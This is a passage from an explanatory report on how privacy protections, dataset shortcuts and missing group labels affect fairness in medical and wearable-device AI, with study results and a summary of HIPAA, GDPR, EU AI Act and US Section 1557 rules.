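Differences between Black and White patients, and between men and women, hardly changed. This is not very reassuring, because a model that guessed at random for everyone would perform equally badly for every group. The researchers therefore also estimated how much each group's training records helped predictions for other patients. The most helpful group for Black patients was other Black patients when the model was trained without privacy protection, but White patients when it was trained with strong protection.

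That result is weak evidence of harm. The estimates varied enormously between patients. Under strong privacy, Black patients' records still had a slightly helpful average influence on Black patients (0.12), while White patients' records had a harmful one (−0.40). Influence is also different from accuracy. The loss is clearer for patients who died, a small minority whose records had been the most useful for predicting death. The average influence of their records fell from 2.28 to 0.04.

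The X-ray result probably exaggerates how much privacy protection reduces accuracy. The AUC had already fallen to 0.51 at the researchers' weakest privacy setting, where ε was about 174,000. An ε that large guarantees almost no privacy, so most of the drop must have come from the way they trained the model.

### Newer medical results

Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained models on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets and found that a model's pretraining matters a great deal. In the table, each arrow runs from the result under ordinary training to the result under strict privacy (ε of at most 1). The age gap is the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among three age bands. The last column gives the lowest AUC among those age bands and the two sexes.

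| What the model had learned from beforehand | AUC | Age gap | Worst-served group, strict privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled chest X-rays | 0.871 → 0.821 | 0.039 → 0.044 | 0.782 |
| Labelled chest X-rays, with privacy | 0.844 → 0.772 | 0.061 → 0.072 | 0.697 |
| Unlabelled web images | 0.857 → 0.732 | 0.050 → 0.062 | 0.663 |
| Labelled everyday photographs | 0.846 → 0.668 | 0.066 → 0.062 | 0.613 |
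| Nothing | 0.639 → 0.521 | 0.048 → 0.036 | 0.498 |

Privacy widened the age gap for three of the starting points and narrowed it for the other two, which also produced the two least accurate models under strict privacy. The changes were small, and the main results give no margins of error for them. A hospital that looked only at the gap might choose the model whose predictions were close to guessing in every group.

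Models first trained on other images did worst for patients aged 70 or over. A shortage of X-rays from older patients can't be the whole reason, since at least a quarter of the X-rays in the Stanford collection came from people aged 74 or older. The researchers could not test for racial differences, because their versions of the datasets don't record race.

Small group size probably mattered more in an earlier experiment with speech. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2024), in *Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders*, used recordings of 2,839 German speakers. At ε = 7.5, overall accuracy fell from 99.1% to 95.3%, and the gap between men and women stayed below two percentage points. But accuracy in detecting cleft lip and palate fell by 10.2 points for people aged 15 to 30, compared with 3.7 for children. The training data included 290 children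 with the condition and only 37 people in the older group. The test covered just 21 people in the older group, so the size of the gap between the age groups is uncertain. That gap was also smaller at stricter privacy settings.

Stricter privacy did widen the accuracy gap between the sexes. Without privacy protection, accuracy in detecting dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech, was 1.0 point lower for men than for women. The gap grew to 1.9 points at ε = 7.5 and 6.5 points at ε = 0.87, the stricter setting.

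Some research finds little added harm. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* used 193,311 chest X-rays and reports that the private model kept 97% of the ordinary model's AUC, with only a mild effect on fairness by sex, age and other illnesses. The review of medical deep learning concludes that the effect on fairness depends heavily on the data and the task, and that only a handful of studies have checked it.

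A hospital can also release *synthetic records*, which describe invented patients that a model generates to resemble real ones. In 2020, Chin-Cheong and colleagues found that classifiers trained on synthetic hospital records with strong differential privacy (ε = 1) performed roughly 17% worse than those trained on real records. They found no added bias between the sexes or between three broad age groups. However, *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports that private synthetic data can preserve overall accuracy but often makes fairness worse for minority groups. A generator trained on few patients of a particular kind tends to produce few convincing records of such patients.

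Altering voices can also worsen detection more in one group than in another. In *Addressing challenges in speaker anonymization to maintain utility while ensuring privacy*, anonymising recordings lowered the AUC for dysarthria from 0.968 to 0.928 in men, but only from 0.990 to 0.978 in women. For dysglossia, a speech disorder caused by changes in the mouth or throat, accuracy did not fall in either sex.

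### Who benefits from the protection

Weakening privacy protections to help small groups could expose the people in them. Shen and colleagues simulated an attack on a system that predicted mood from the Fitbit data of 4,274 medical interns. The system used *federated learning*, in which the data stay on each person's device and only updates to the model leave it. An attacker who saw those updates could still pick out the interns with below-average mood, with an AUC above 0.90 in the worst case.

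The strongest differential privacy tested cut the attacker's AUC to about 0.59, but the model then explained 10 percentage points less of the variation in mood and took 43% longer to train. The participants who most needed privacy were also the easiest to expose. Suriyakumar and colleagues reject giving unusual patients less privacy because it would force those patients to choose between risking a leak and accepting worse care.

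### Audits without group labels

Without group labels, a company running the step-count screen would see that the screen found 120 of 200 ill people, a sensitivity of 60%, but not that sensitivity was 80% in one group and 40% in the other.

Few researchers who work on mobile devices report comparisons between groups. In *The State of Algorithmic Fairness in Mobile Human-Computer Interaction*, Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) screened 90 papers published between 2017 and 2022 at MobileHCI, a conference on how people use mobile devices, and found 14 that compared results between groups. That is 16% of the papers screened, or about 5% of all 261 the conference published. The 5% figure slightly understates how common such comparisons are, because some of the 261 papers had no predictive model to test. Most of the 14 reported participants' gender, but none reported race, and none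 used a method to reduce bias.

The same team's *(Un)fair devices* (2023) reviewed a leading journal on wearable and mobile computing, and they later extended the review to cover papers up to 2025. Of the 957 papers that matched their search terms, 89 compared performance between groups. They also point out that an Apple paper on the accuracy of its watch's fitness estimate did not mention race or give results by demographic group.

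Zhang and colleagues could check depression algorithms for bias by immigration status and sexual orientation because the students had reported both. Most companies don't have this information. Some can guess people's groups from other data, as Bing does with age and sex, but wrong guesses can hide part of a gap between groups.

### Looking for shortcuts in the data

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed to check a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. G-AUDIT measures the utility and detectability of attributes such as age or the hospital. *Utility* is how strongly an attribute is related to the diagnosis in the data. *Detectability* is how well software can infer the attribute from the image or text. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible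 shortcut, because a model could recognise it and rely on it instead of signs of the illness.

They tested the tool on 25,331 photographs of skin marks, labelled as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

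Image height can reveal the camera or the clinic, though it has nothing to do with cancer. If a cancer clinic supplied most of the tall images, a model could learn to associate that clinic's camera with cancer. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026), Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins gives a similar example, the rulers that cancer clinics often place beside a growth. A patient using a phone at home has no ruler. Drenkow and colleagues estimate that relying completely on a shortcut of this strength could lower a model's AUC by about 0.2 in use.

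The zero for skin colour means that skin colour didn't help to predict which marks were malignant in this dataset. A model could still miss more cancers on dark skin if it had seen too few examples.

The tool can also miss indirect links to a group. In a set of medical notes, the hospital department was a more useful clue than race or sex for two of three tasks. But about 95% of the patients in the children's department were Black, so a model that identified the department would also gain information about race.

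G-AUDIT could probably have flagged the recruitment problem in the COVID-19 recordings, because the researchers had noted where each volunteer came from. But it can't test an attribute that nobody recorded. In the skin study, the researchers had to leave out every image with a missing attribute, so an audit could exclude people who don't state their group.

### Fairness without group labels

Some methods try to reduce unequal errors between groups without knowing anyone's group, by giving more weight to people for whom the model does badly. *Fairness Without Demographics in Human-Centered Federated Learning* (2024) gives one reason for using them, which is that collecting sensitive attributes conflicts with federated learning's aim of keeping data on people's devices.

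Roy, Sharma and Salekin (2026) present a method called Flare in *Ethical Fairness without Demographics in Human-Centered AI*. Flare first trains one model for everyone. It then clusters the data by how similar the recordings are, how large the model's errors are, and how much the predictions would shift if the model changed slightly. Finally, it trains a separate version of the model for each cluster, penalising any error larger than the shared model's error on the same record. This penalty is meant to help one cluster without harming another.

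Roy and colleagues tested Flare on three datasets and scored each person separately. The average F1 score rose from 0.62 to 0.73 for detecting high blood sugar, from 0.87 to 0.89 for detecting stress, and from 0.57 to 0.63 for detecting good or bad mood. They also reported improvements for groups defined by sex, age and ethnicity, which Flare had not received as inputs.

These datasets contained only 11, 76 and 85 people. Dividing 11 people into three age bands leaves about four in each, so the comparisons between groups provide little evidence of how Flare would work in a large screening programme. On the mood data, an older method that gives more weight to difficult cases did almost as well in the comparison by ethnicity, scoring 0.627 against Flare's 0.633. The researchers still needed group labels to check whether Flare had worked.

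A*STAR's *F(AI)rness without the full picture* (2026) reports that a different way of reweighting the training data, also without demographic information, beat existing methods on several standard datasets. Such methods can backfire when the medical labels are wrong. If a model correctly flags women whose illness doctors overlooked, those flags count as errors under the training labels. A method that concentrates on errors would then push the model to overlook these women too.

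### Reasons not to collect group labels

A person who agrees to share step counts has not necessarily agreed to disclose their race or sexual orientation. A company that collects this information for an audit could also use it for other purposes. Suriyakumar and colleagues mention fears that private companies could link health data to their own records, leading to higher insurance premiums or unwanted advertising.

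Asking for such details may also drive people away. Shen and colleagues cite research in which privacy concerns made people less willing to use health apps, especially young people and those with stigmatised illnesses. If answers are voluntary, the people who distrust the company most will be missing from the audit. Making the questions compulsory could keep them out of the screening programme.

The categories can also be too crude to be useful. The intern study put Indian and Chinese participants in a single "Asian" category of 980 people. The study had only four Native Americans and one Pacific Islander. Nobody can estimate a group's error rate from one person, and publishing the result would reveal whether the model was right about that person.

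A compromise is to collect group labels from volunteers in a validation study but leave them out of the product, as Apple did with its high-blood-pressure alert.

### What American privacy law removes

HIPAA, the main American law on medical privacy, allows hospitals to share de-identified records more freely. Under its *Safe Harbor* method, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier. The table summarises what must be removed and what can stay.

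| Information | Safe Harbor rule |
|---|---|
| Names, contact details, record numbers, device numbers | Remove |
| Voice prints, fingerprints, full-face photographs | Remove |
| Location | Remove anything smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a postcode area with more than 20,000 people |
| Dates tied to the patient | Keep only the year |
| Age | Keep up to 89, then combine as "90 or older" |
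| Sex, race, diagnoses, test results | Can stay |

The hospital also must not know of a way to identify someone from the remaining data. Safe Harbor allows sex and race to stay, so a model can still use them and auditors can still compare its results by sex or race. They cannot separately audit results for people in their late nineties. Because dates are reduced to the year, a researcher could not tell whether a record of someone staying at home came from before or during the first pandemic lockdown.

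HIPAA's list of identifiers doesn't mention step counts or heart rates. Its last item is any other unique identifying characteristic, which might cover some recordings. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite researchers who used face recognition to identify people from brain scans, even though a scan is not a photograph. HIPAA offers a second method, in which an expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small.

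The law covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and companies that handle data for them. A search engine or fitness app that collects data for itself usually falls outside it.

### Anonymous data in Europe

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, has no comparable list. Under Recital 26, data are anonymous if nobody could identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used, taking account of cost, time and available technology. Singling someone out counts as identification. Data with a code in place of the name are *pseudonymised*, and they remain personal data for anyone who can reasonably link the code back to the person.

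In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. A set of search logs with random user numbers could be personal data for the company that can look up the accounts but anonymous for an outside researcher who can't. Phone locations are so distinctive that a researcher may find it hard to show that a detailed trace is anonymous.

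The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, but not to sex or age as such. A European company therefore faces fewer legal obstacles to checking its screening errors by age than by ethnicity.

### Using sensitive data to correct bias

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Medical software generally counts as high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it.

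The provider has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to correct the bias. It has to restrict access to the data, document why it needs the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period has ended. It also can't pass the data to anyone else under this exception, which makes independent audits harder.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would extend the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use them. It would also postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, which under the original Act start in August 2026, or August 2027 for products such as medical devices. Developers need to check the latest consolidated text before they rely on the exception or those dates.

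### The American rule on decision tools

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by healthcare providers and insurers that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation under that section (45 CFR 92.210) forbids them to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through *patient care decision support tools*, which include AI used in screening and diagnosis.

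Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. This second duty clearly covers a formula with a race field, but it may not cover a model that receives only a pulse signal, even if that signal is a proxy for age and sex. The general ban still applies to both.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but left the duties on decision tools in place for the other characteristics. Enforcement is less certain, because an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal effects without discriminatory intent, and most errors in automated screening are of that kind. The regulation also doesn't require providers to collect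 group labels or calculate error rates by group.
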